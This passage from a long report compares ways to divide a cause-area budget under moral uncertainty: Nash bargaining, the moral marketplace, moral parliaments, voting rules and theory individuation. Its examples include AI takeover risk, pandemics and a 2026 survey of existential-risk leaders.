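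In the *moral marketplace* proposed by Kaczmarek and colleagues, each representative starts with a share of the budget equal to the credence in their worldview and may spend it as they like. The disagreement point is therefore the proportional split. Representatives make a deal only if it leaves each of them better off than spending their own share, and they choose the deal that maximizes the unweighted Nash product. If each worldview values only its own cause, they have nothing to trade, and the budget again stays at 40/25/20/15.

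The marketplace also has an answer to Mining Safari, the case in which a rescuer could save giraffes or canaries. Dividing the bricks for one shaft between two owners would be useless, so each representative gets a lottery ticket instead. A coin toss between their favourite options would give Singer's view an expected value of 15 and Kagan's 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8 on the figures that Kaczmarek and colleagues print, or 18 and 9 on the corrected count. On either set of figures, both representatives agree to block neither shaft.

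### What happens if they fail to agree

Real negotiators face an actual disagreement point, such as a strike if wage talks fail, but imaginary representatives do not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that theorists can therefore choose whichever disagreement point makes the theory work best. They consider three candidates: doing nothing, a lottery in which each representative's chance of dictating the outcome equals the credence in their view, and an imaginary outcome that is as bad for each view as its worst available option.

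The choice can make a large difference. In one example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications.

| Project | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
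| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views. If only the first three applications had arrived, the worst result would be 10 on the all-animals view and 0 on the other. Measured from there, disease eradication gains 5 and 9, for a product of 45, and cash gains 0 and 10, for a product of 0, so disease eradication wins. But the migraine application lowers the worst result on the all-animals view to −50. Disease eradication now gains 65 and 9, for a product of 585, and cash gains 60 and 10, for a product of 600. Cash now wins because of a proposal that nobody would fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring any option that is worse than another on at least one view and better on none.

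A strong fallback also helps a party in the running example. Suppose the community has a standing grant of 30 units for pandemics. If talks fail, the grant continues and the other 70 units go unspent. The parties therefore bargain over only the 70, with credences as weights, and the budget ends up at 28 for AI risk, 47.5 for pandemics, 14 for nuclear war and 10.5 for other work. Pandemics now get the most money because of the standing grant, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

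The marketplace's disagreement point follows from an idea about ownership, which is an advantage because nobody has to adjust it case by case. But that idea, that each worldview owns a share equal to the credence in it, is the same proportionality principle that proved hard to justify.

Lloyd raises a different problem, about attitudes to risk. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in a view that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. If both views are risk-neutral and the disagreement point is the lottery, they agree to split the money 60/40. If the health view is somewhat risk-averse, its representative will accept less money to avoid the lottery, and the share for global health falls to about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a dislike of risk should reduce a moral view's influence.

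Some moral theories also treat risk in ways that the Nash rule can't represent. Lloyd's *property rights* theory, an earlier relative of the marketplace, therefore uses another rule. Each representative starts by listing only its favourite deals among those that waste nothing and leave nobody worse off than without a deal. The representatives then gradually lengthen their lists until some deal appears on every list. This rule needs less information because the representatives only have to rank the deals.

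### When they find common ground

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a case called Procreation to show what bargaining adds to a proportional split. Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people seriously harms them. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or the Against Malaria Foundation. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her money that go to each. The two views score her giving as

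- 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* for total utilitarianism
- −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* for anti-natalism.

If each representative spends half of Jane's money on their favourite programme, the effects cancel and both views score 0. Since the disagreement point is 0 for both, the Nash product is the two scores multiplied together, or 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)². It is largest, at 9, when all the money goes to malaria and each view scores 3.

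The deal depends on Jane's credences. If she had 70 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, the proportional split would score 4 on that view, so its representative would refuse to give everything to malaria, which scores only 3. The Nash solution would then put about 34 per cent of the money into fertility, 66 per cent into malaria and nothing into contraception.

The running example has no such conflict, but its four views could share common ground. Suppose the community could also fund a fifth project, such as preparing governments for disasters of any kind, and that on every view a unit spent there does 0.6 times as much good as a unit spent on that view's best cause. If all 100 units go to the shared project, each view gets the equivalent of 60 units in its own cause, compared with 40, 25, 20 and 15 under the proportional split. All four representatives gain, and the Nash solution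 puts the whole budget into the shared project.

A much less attractive project can also draw in a lot of money. With constant returns, the marketplace gives these results:

| Value of a shared unit on every view | Shared project | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
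| 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for 0.3, three-quarters of the money goes to a project that every view rates less than a third as valuable as its own best cause. This is odd but not a mistake, because each unit spent on the shared project benefits all four views at once. The AI-risk view gets 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 from the shared project and 20 from its own cause, a total of 42.5 instead of 40. The other three views also gain.

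The credence-weighted average over the four views rises from 28.5 to 31.75. But if the views share a scale and the stakes are equal, giving everything to AI risk would raise the average to 40. So anyone who trusts a common scale should reject the bargain in this row. When the shared project is worth 0.6, maximizing expected value and bargaining both lead to giving it everything.

The result also depends on the disagreement point. If the community used credences as weights and measured gains against a baseline of no spending, the row for 0.3 would become about 86 for the shared project and 14 for AI risk. The AI-risk view would then get the equivalent of 40 units, the same as it could have had without a deal.

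Worldviews can also compromise on an existing cause. Pandemics, for instance, ranked first or second on every view in the earlier table. Suppose a unit spent on pandemics is worth 0.6 on each of the other three views, and that the views otherwise value only their own causes. The marketplace then gives pandemics about 96 units and AI risk the remaining 4. AI risk gets those 4 because the proportional split was already worth 55 units to its representative, who insists on slightly more than 60.

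### Trading across decisions

Representatives who disagree about every decision can still trade if they care most about different ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person but strongly favours spending the money on reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping homeless people but strongly opposes the killing.

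| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the representatives settle both questions together, each gives way on the decision that matters less to them. Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction, and both views score 9. If they settle each question separately, neither has anything to offer the other, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each time. Both views then have an expected score of 0, with a one-in-four chance that Jenny will kill someone and help the homeless, which is close to the worst plan on either view.

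Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of *small worlds*. The verdict depends on how many decisions one puts on the table, and any choice short of planning a whole life at once seems arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on a fixed common scale does not have this problem as long as the decisions are separable, because the best choice in each is also part of the best overall plan. (Some versions that build a scale from the available options do have it.)

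Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a natural limit. A theory of this kind is meant to guide decisions, so the options should be all the plans a person is able to decide on at that moment, a view they call *decisionism*. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should, but nobody can decide today how to act in every situation for the rest of their life.

The reply works well for Jenny but is less convincing for a community, which can change what it is able to decide. A foundation that sets its budget cause by cause could instead hold one meeting about the whole budget, or about the next five years. Decisionism gives a different verdict for each arrangement but doesn't settle which one to adopt. The foundation should probably choose the larger meeting if its staff can handle the complexity, because deciding more things together allows more possible trades.

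Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, under constant returns, their version of the Nash rule ranks a 40/25/20/15 split of the budget equally with a lottery that gives one cause everything, with those same percentage chances. A representative is then indifferent between 40 units for certain and a 40 per cent chance of 100. Most people who want to split the budget would not be equally happy with the lottery. Diminishing returns would explain their preference, but then maximising expected value can explain it too. Lloyd is less sure that the equivalence is implausible. The marketplace partly avoids the objection, since its representatives start with the split and have no reason to exchange it for a lottery that is no better.

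In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They softened this in the published 2024 version, finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Fixed budgets and missed trades

Many funders divide their money between worldviews without bargaining. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, by Nuño Sempere, criticises the simplest method, giving each cause a fixed amount every year.

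A funder's choices imply a range for how much it values one cause relative to another. In Sempere's example, one year's grants imply that a unit of good in the green cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the red one. The next year, opportunities are worse in the green cause and better in the red one, but the budgets stay the same. The funder now makes green grants it would have rejected a year earlier and turns down red grants it would have made. These choices can imply a relative value outside the earlier range.

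The inconsistency leaves both causes worse off by their own standards than they could be. For example, suppose the next unit spent on AI risk does 2 units of good this year and 1 next year, while the next unit spent on pandemics does 1 this year and 2 next year. If the funder moves 10 units of spending from pandemics to AI risk this year and moves 10 back next year, AI risk gains 20 units of good and then loses 10, while pandemics lose 10 and then gain 20, so each cause ends up 10 ahead. The trade works like a loan from the pandemic budget to the AI risk budget. Each representative can see that the loan is worth making by comparing the two years within their own cause, without comparing the two kinds of good.

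Lloyd's theory allows for such deals. In one case, a decision maker receives 100 units of money now and 100 later, and has equal credence in two theories. The best option is available only now according to one theory, and only later according to the other. If each theory's representative spends half the money both times, both score 750. If one spends the first 100 units and the other spends the second, both score 1,100. Representatives can also trade different kinds of resources. For example, one who thinks the world needs researchers could buy working hours from one who thinks it needs donations.

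Sempere accepts that trading can recover the missed gains but still regards it as a hack. Negotiated exchange rates would be "dangling", because they would depend on arbitrary things such as each side's starting position, skill and stubbornness. Sempere thinks a funder would probably do better to ask how much it values progress in each cause and then maximise the total.

The Nash rule removes the influence of skill and stubbornness because it calculates the deal from the gains alone. It still depends on a starting position, though, as Abdullah's rats and the standing grant for pandemics show. Sempere's alternative has a similar weakness if the funder's worldviews share no scale, since the funder would then have little basis for choosing the exchange rate. But Gustafsson's point about arbitrary rates applies here. Keeping the rate fixed at least prevents the funder from passing up options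 that are better on every view.

Both remedies also require forecasts of what the next grant would achieve in each cause. Sempere considers such estimates fairly advanced in global health, early-stage in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative long-term work. Many worthwhile trades in long-term causes may therefore be impossible to identify, so a fixed budget may lose less than the theory suggests.

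### A parliament of worldviews

In 2006, Nick Bostrom suggested another way to picture the negotiation, the *moral parliament*, which he developed with Toby Ord. Each worldview gets delegates in proportion to the credence in it, and the delegates debate, make deals and vote. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) is the first detailed treatment of the idea.

An ordinary majority vote would let any view with more than half the delegates ignore the rest. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions to a small group whose favourite option it fears. To prevent a fringe option from winning by luck, they add a trick that no real parliament could use, in which the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery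 will decide but the option with the most votes wins.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. Her leading view, in which she has 40 per cent credence, is that only human welfare matters, and it favours the pork pie she would most enjoy. She has 30 per cent credence in a view on which pigs matter but clams do not, 20 per cent in a view that forbids pork, and 10 per cent in a view on which all animals matter. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, because few delegates would put it first but nobody strongly opposes it.

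The same procedure can produce very different budgets depending on who writes the motion. If the 40 delegates for AI risk and the 60 others vote on which single cause gets everything, and find no compromise, AI risk wins with the most votes. If they can also propose ways to divide the money, and returns diminish, every delegate prefers a guaranteed 40/25/20/15 split to a lottery for the whole budget, so they have good reason to vote for the split.

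Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament's votes can also be inconsistent. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Bundling decisions reduces such problems, but the bundle soon becomes too complicated to be useful. They also point out that political theorists have not agreed on a design for a parliament that moral philosophers could borrow.

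Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that shows how much the parliament's design matters. Users choose worldviews, give them delegates and select a way of combining their judgements. The tool scores each of 19 hypothetical projects under each worldview, based on whom the project benefits, what kind of good it does, how large its effects are and how risky it is.

In one test, the builders modelled the effective altruism community. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind, roughly in line with the movement's 2019 survey, and a quarter of these utilitarians cared only about reducing suffering. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

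| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Mostly large-scale projects to reduce catastrophic risk |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A spread across all three areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of all |

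The builders assumed diminishing returns, which explains some of the spreading, but they found the same general pattern without that assumption.

Even with bargaining, the results depended on guesses about stakes. One project, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for laws against existential threats. When the builders made its effects ten times as large, it went from doing badly to being a favourite under both Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness, though not under approval voting. Scale invariance protects against a view that inflates all its values together, but not against an inflated estimate for one project.

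Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* applies the tool to how effective altruists should spend money on growing their movement, a question closer to the one facing a community with a plurality priority. Its four worldviews favour a mass movement across many causes, a small elite focused on AI safety, an elite working on many causes, or an appeal to mainstream donors. They also differ in their attitude to risk. The delegates choose among five invented projects: AI safety videos, advertising for a giving pledge, groups at elite universities, AI safety fellowships and work with the press.

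The model assumes that all five projects have effects of similar size, which Rethink Priorities calls unrealistic. Rethink Priorities has no reliable data on how well such projects attract committed members, and the results change a good deal with the assumed sizes. It therefore endorses no particular division of the money and offers the model as a template for people with better numbers. When applying the tool to global health charities, it also concedes that it can be hard to tell which method of combining views is right for a given problem. A community that adopts the tool still has to choose a method, and in the nine-project test that choice alone could move the whole budget to shrimp.

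### Who would enforce the deal?

Real donors might break a bargain that imaginary representatives are assumed to keep. As Kaczmarek and colleagues note, Ord has defended the same kind of compromise between actual people with different moral views, which he calls *moral trade*. Two donors who would otherwise fund opposing campaigns can both do better by their own standards if they agree to fund something else.

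The numbers from Procreation show why this is difficult. Suppose Jane's two theories belong to two donors who each have half the money. If both keep a promise to fund malaria, each scores 3. If one secretly funds fertility instead, that donor scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, and the other scores −3.5. Each donor scores higher by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, but if both break it they are back at 0. To prevent this, they could give their money to a third party who releases it only when both have paid, or they could donate in small instalments and stop as soon as one appears to cheat.

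Donors who trade need to check what each would have done without the trade, as well as whether the payments were made. Someone who already planned to fund malaria prevention might pretend to favour contraception to win a concession. A donor could also start a campaign just to be paid to end it. Community members who know each other's views and past giving are better placed than strangers to spot this.

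Real bargains also depend on who owns the money. If donors who favour AI risk hold 70 of the 100 units, they can put 70 into AI risk without anyone's agreement, even if the community's credence in that view is only 0.40. Bargaining between donors would then produce a budget quite different from the marketplace's recommendation for the community as a whole.

A single foundation avoids most of these problems, since the same people sign all the grants, but its beliefs can change before a trade is complete. Suppose its pandemics programme lends 10 units to its AI risk programme, and the foundation then loses much of its confidence in the worldview behind the pandemics programme before the loan is due. Lloyd argues that people should not be bound by credences they have abandoned. They should instead work out what the representatives would have agreed to if today's credences and evidence had held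 all along, so the pandemics programme might get back less than it lent. Lloyd can stipulate that the representatives expect every contract to hold, but the programme's staff have no such guarantee and may sensibly refuse to lend.

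## Does it matter how causes are grouped and how they affect one another?

Every way of dividing the budget starts from a list of causes or worldviews, and a community could have drawn up a different list. "AI risk", for example, covers at least two dangers. In a misaligned AI takeover, an AI system with goals its makers never intended takes control away from people. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a small group uses AI that obeys them to seize power permanently. Suppose the community's 40 per cent credence in AI risk consists of 22 per cent for the first and 18 per cent for the second.

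Splitting AI risk gives pandemics the highest credence, at 25 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the dangers. A community that follows "my favourite theory" would therefore move its whole budget from AI risk to pandemics. Someone who wanted AI back on top could also split pandemics into attacks by states, at 13 per cent, and attacks by terrorists, at 12 per cent. Misaligned AI takeover would then have the highest credence, at 22 per cent. Someone else could return to the original list and merge pandemics and nuclear war into one cause, which would have 45 per cent to AI risk's 40.

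The other rules react differently. With equal stakes and no outside money, the two AI causes together get these amounts:

| Rule | AI risk as one cause | AI risk as two separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the highest credence | 100 | 0 |
| Proportional split | 40 | 40 |
| Diminishing returns, eta 0.375 | 66 | 38 |
| Diminishing returns, eta 0.5 | 56 | 39 |
| Diminishing returns, eta 1 | 40 | 40 |
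| Diminishing returns, eta 2 | 32 | 40 |

### One field or two?

The share for AI falls from 56 to 39 when someone rewrites the list because the two columns describe different situations. The fall may look like a serious flaw in the allocation formula, but each figure is right for its own situation. In the first column, every unit spent on AI risk helps against both dangers, so it has a 40 per cent chance of doing good. In the second, each unit helps against only one danger, so its chance is 22 or 18 per cent. The community should therefore spend 56 units on AI if the same projects reduce both dangers, however it lists them, and 39 in total if the dangers need different projects.

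Two separate fields also each have their own good early projects. This matters most when returns fall steeply, and it is why the split raises the AI total when eta is 2.

Work on one kind of takeover may also partly reduce the risk of the other. One attendee at a 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk named information security as a way to avoid takeover. Good security might stop a thief from stealing a powerful AI system and also stop the system from escaping. If work on either danger is half as useful against the other, the expected good of the first unit rises from 0.22 to 0.31 for misaligned takeover and from 0.18 to 0.29 for human takeover. With an eta of 0.5, the two fields together should then get about 59 units, slightly more than AI risk got as a single cause.

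Work on one danger could also make the other worse. Research that makes AI systems obey their owners helps prevent misaligned takeover, but a would-be dictator wants an obedient AI too. If each unit of that research did half a unit of harm on the human-takeover view, its expected good would fall to 0.22 − 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.13, below every other cause on the list. A community that discussed both dangers only as "AI risk" could easily miss this harm.

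A community that maximises expected good can settle arguments about how to group causes by estimating what each project would achieve if each view were right. The grouping then makes no difference. This takes a lot of work and requires a common scale for comparing value across views. Rules that don't use a common scale have more trouble settling these arguments.

### The individuation problem

Philosophers call this the problem of *theory individuation*, the question of when two versions of a moral theory count as one theory. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. Under "my favourite theory", she may kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she has 30 per cent credence in each.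 Both still permit the killing, but the theory that forbids it now has the highest credence, so she must not kill.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they require different actions. This makes the count less arbitrary, but it splits theories very finely. In one example, Tracy is almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, and in rare cases the exact figure would change what she should do. Each possible figure therefore counts as a separate theory with a tiny credence. Utilitarianism, which she thinks is probably false, can then become her favourite theory, and following it would mean ignoring inequality.

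The same would happen to causes. Any two research programmes on AI safety will eventually compete for a grant, so by this test the views behind them are different. The community would end up with hundreds of views, each with a fraction of a per cent of its credence, and the top priority might be a cause with few supporters who happen to agree on the details.

Voting can go wrong in the opposite direction. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied how to train software agents to act on several moral theories at once. In one example, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The agent has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours diverting the trolley, and 40 per cent in a theory of strict duties, which forbids it. Each theory gets a voting budget equal to the agent's credence in it,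 and the strength of its vote is the square root of the budget it uses. This common design is meant to make strong votes use disproportionately more of the budget.

- With two theories, the votes are √0.6 ≈ 0.77 for diverting the trolley and √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts it.
- If the theory of duties splits into two versions with 20 per cent each, both opposed to diverting the trolley, they cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them, and the agent does nothing.

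Splitting hurt Sophie's utilitarianism, but here it helps the theory that splits. To correct this, Ecoffet and Lehman give every theory the same voting budget and multiply its final vote by the credence in it. The two versions then cast 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the weighted vote, the same share as the undivided theory.

As they point out, this protects a theory only while its versions recommend the same thing, and the two AI views recommend different things. If the votes for each of the five views go to that view's own cause, pandemics still win with 25 against 22 and 18. A community could avoid this by first asking whether to fund AI at all, but then the result depends on who writes the question.

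They also suggest, following MacAskill, that theories that share a scale should first be averaged into one, and that only the theories that remain incomparable should vote. This does more to determine which views belong on the list. If the people worried about the two kinds of takeover disagree only about the facts, they form a single worldview with 40 per cent credence.

### An extra seat at the bargaining table

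The result of bargaining can also depend on how views are listed, though not in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's credence-weighted version. If a view with 40 per cent credence and a gain of *g* is split into two identical copies with 22 and 18 per cent, the copies together contribute *g*^0.22 × *g*^0.18 = *g*^0.40 to the product, the same as the single view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage over "my favourite theory".

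The moral marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues uses the unweighted product of the representatives' gains. They call the difference from a weighted product unimportant for their purposes, but it matters when the list of representatives changes. In the earlier example of a shared project worth 0.3 per unit on every view, the marketplace allocated 75 units to that project, 20 to AI risk and 5 to pandemics. Suppose the AI view now has two representatives, with the same aims but separate budgets of 22 and 18. Their gain is then counted twice in the product, so the deal shifts in their favour, to 70 for the shared project, 23 for AI risk, 6 for pandemics and 1 for nuclear war.

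If the two AI representatives instead care only about their own kind of takeover, the shared project gets almost 99 units and AI gets no money of its own. This result is less troubling, because five parties with nothing else in common have more reason to fund what they all value. The extra 3 units in the first case are harder to defend, since nobody's beliefs or aims have changed. Using credences as weights would remove the extra units, but it would also mean giving up the marketplace's simple idea of owners who trade as equals.

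### Are the usual worldviews the right ones?

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks large funders have grouped causes in the wrong way. As Chappell describes it, Open Philanthropy divided its giving among three worldviews: one focused on humans and animals in the near term, one on only humans in the near term, and one on the long-term future. These worldviews differ on whether humans matter more just for being human and whether only present beings matter. Chappell finds neither question especially uncertain, which leaves the humans-only worldview with weak foundations. Anyone who cares only about welfare in the near term might have to prioritize vast numbers of shrimp over poor people.

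Chappell suggests three other groups:

- pure suffering reduction, which covers most work for animals;
- reliable growth in the world's capacities, which covers global health and development;
- long shots with a very high potential impact, such as work on existential risk.

People who disagree about these groups are mainly unsure how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and how much good a healthy person goes on to do for others. Chappell thinks these doubts, which are largely empirical, are much more reasonable. The new grouping would also put some grants in different groups. For example, pain relief for fetuses would compete with animal welfare for funding, because it reduces suffering without doing much for the world's capacities.

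Critics replied that a funder who took capacity growth seriously would drop the usual global health charities and favour education, and people likely to contribute most, over people in extreme poverty. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that people there would probably still come first. Another objection was that many donors value saving lives whatever follows from it, and none of the three groups is based on that value. Chappell sees no principled reason to value saving a life separately from the good that life contains. The dispute is partly about whether a worldview must be well justified to get a share of the money, or only held by thoughtful people.

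Chappell's grouping also divides the long-term causes. Chappell places pandemic preparedness between the groups, describing it as much more robust than work on AI risk but lower in expected value. A community that is mainly unsure how far to trust speculative estimates might therefore group AI risk with other long-term work, at a combined credence of 55 per cent, and pandemics with nuclear war, at 45 per cent. Its top priority would then have majority credence, even though its credence in each of the four causes had not changed.

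### A survey that split AI risk

A February 2026 survey of people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, listed the two kinds of takeover separately. Respondents rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas on the current margin, using a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

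| Area | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures (making the long-term future good, beyond mere survival) | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The slight lean towards less work on misaligned takeover came almost entirely from people who expect advanced AI later. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of AI that could do over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who named 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who named a later year leaned substantially towards less. A single question about "AI risk" would have hidden both this disagreement and the large gap in support for work on the two kinds of takeover.

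The question was about additional resources, so the scores don't measure which danger respondents think is more important. One respondent considered all the areas extremely important and scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed.

Respondents also disagreed about the list itself. One would have made a slowdown or pause in AI development a separate category and given it the top score. Another regarded the welfare of digital minds, which had its own entry, as part of better futures. The survey also asked people to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The same kind of work can address several kinds of danger, so these choices can't be inferred from how respondents scored the categories.

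Critics objected to both the sample and the question. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to a particular cluster of opinion, then gave them widely read memos in which prominent members of that cluster recommended more work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critic did. Another commenter listed groups, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, whose strongest critics of the consensus should be there. An attendee thought that about half of those groups were decently represented.

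The objection to the wording is harder to answer. Some respondents may have wanted the whole field to grow and given almost everything a positive score. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so more for one area meant less for another. A score of −0.14 means something different in each case. The gap of 0.92 between the two kinds of takeover is better evidence than either score alone, because it depends less on how respondents read the question, but the group surveyed was small and unusual.

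### When AI undercuts other work and when it outweighs it

This report has so far mostly treated causes separately, but AI could affect every other problem on the list. Some people conclude that nothing else is worth funding. In an essay on short AI timelines, Rethink Priorities distinguishes two claims behind this conclusion. One is that AI *undercuts* work on other causes by making it useless or nearly so. The other is that AI merely *outweighs* this work, which is still as valuable as ever but does less good than the same resources spent on AI.

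Bednets illustrate the second claim. A net lasts about three years, so unless AI transforms the world within that time, it will protect as many children as it would have anyway. A donor may still think AI safety research does more good per dollar. AI is more likely to undercut research into a health system that will take 20 years to build. If AI transforms the world next year, that research is probably wasted, but if the change takes two decades, the research may still be very useful.

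Rethink Priorities examines three arguments for undercutting. The first is that well-behaved, superhuman AI will soon solve the other problems. This is plausible for developing a new malaria drug, since nobody will use AI to oppose that work. It is less plausible where the obstacle is political. Effective treatments for HIV already exist, but changes in American policy have removed funding and infrastructure that delivered them. By one estimate, such failures will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. AI could also help both sides of a conflict, for instance by making meat substitutes cheaper and factory farms more profitable.

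The second argument, that nothing else will matter because misaligned AI will kill everyone, justifies only a small shift towards AI risk if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. Other work keeps its value in the remaining 90 per cent of cases. In the running example with logarithmic returns, cutting the value of the other three causes by a tenth raises AI risk's share from 40 units to 43. If the chance were 25 per cent, the share would be 47.

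The third argument is that AI will change the world so much that the community should save its resources and wait. Rethink Priorities replies that this would also count against much current work on AI, since nobody knows what future systems or the laws around them will be like. If the community stops work on a cause, it also loses that cause's experts, who may be hard to replace when it needs them.

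These replies weaken the case for undercutting, but a critic of the essay objected that they miss the main reason people put AI first, which is its importance. Rethink Priorities had deliberately left that question aside. It doubts that AI always outweighs everything else, but the essay doesn't try to prove it. In the allocation formula, the claim that AI undercuts other causes and the claim that it matters more can lead to the same budget. Halving the value of the other three causes has the same effect as doubling the stakes in AI risk. With logarithmic returns, AI risk gets 57 units either way.

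As budgets grow, a cause that AI only outweighs becomes worth funding once the best AI projects have enough money, but a cause that AI has completely undercut never does. Undercutting also tends to affect particular projects, so a community that believes in it should close some projects within each cause, including AI, rather than whole causes.

### When one cause helps another

AI can also make other work more valuable. At present, a law that makes it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon does only a moderate amount of good, because most would-be attackers lack the knowledge to build one. If AI supplies that knowledge, controlling the ingredients becomes much more important. In turn, systems that detect new pathogens and agreements that help governments respond together might be useful in a crisis caused by AI.

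The original four causes, with equal stakes, can show how this affects the budget. Suppose a unit spent on pandemics also does half a unit of good on the AI view, because the AI misuse it covers includes engineered diseases. The shares below are listed in the order AI risk, pandemics, nuclear war and other long-term work.

| Approach | Causes independent | Pandemic work also helps on the AI view |
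|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | 100/0/0/0 | 100/0/0/0 |
| Expected value, constant returns | 100/0/0/0 | 0/100/0/0 |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 40/25/20/15 | 33/37.5/17/12.5 |
| Proportional split | 40/25/20/15 | 40/25/20/15 |
| Moral marketplace, constant returns | 40/25/20/15 | 40/25/20/15 |
| Credence-weighted bargain from no spending, constant returns | 40/25/20/15 | 15/50/20/15 |

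Under expected value, the first unit spent on pandemics is now worth 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.45, compared with 0.40 for AI risk, so pandemics come first. The change doesn't affect "My favourite theory" or the proportional split, because both use only each view's top-ranked cause.

The two bargains give different results because the representatives start with their own money only in the marketplace. There, the AI representative already benefits from the 25 units that the pandemics representative will spend anyway, and has no reason to pay for more. In the weighted bargain, the AI representative can do as well with 15 units for AI and 50 for pandemics as with 40 units for AI alone, since 15 + 50 × 0.5 = 40, and the pandemics representative gets 50 units instead of 25.

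The marketplace handles projects that serve two causes at once better than a proportional split does. Suppose that safeguards against AI-designed pathogens are worth 0.7 per unit on both the AI view and the pandemics view. A proportional split would give the safeguards nothing. If the representatives of the two views bargain over their combined 65 units, they will put about 59.5 into the safeguards and 5.5 into other AI work, and each will do better than by spending alone.

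Causes also affect one another's value because humanity has to survive every extinction risk. If there is a 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity, removing a separate 4 per cent risk from pandemics raises the chance of survival by 3 percentage points (0.75 × 0.04). If AI safety work cuts the first risk to 5 per cent, removing the second adds 3.8 points. Success in AI safety would make pandemic work about a quarter more valuable, which is a reason to maintain that field even while most of the money goes to AI safety.

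Broad budget categories can make causes compete for resources even when one risk makes another worse. In discussing the essay, Rethink Priorities noted that if a funder groups AI with other existential risks and keeps the group's total fixed, any extra resources for AI must come from causes such as pandemics and nuclear war. Growing concern about AI would then cut the biosecurity budget just as AI made biological weapons easier to build.

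## How much should be spent on finding out whether the ranking is wrong?

A community with a sensible list of causes may still rank them wrongly, and it can spend part of its budget on checking the ranking. Such research does little direct good, so it is worth funding only if it is likely enough to change where the rest of the money goes.

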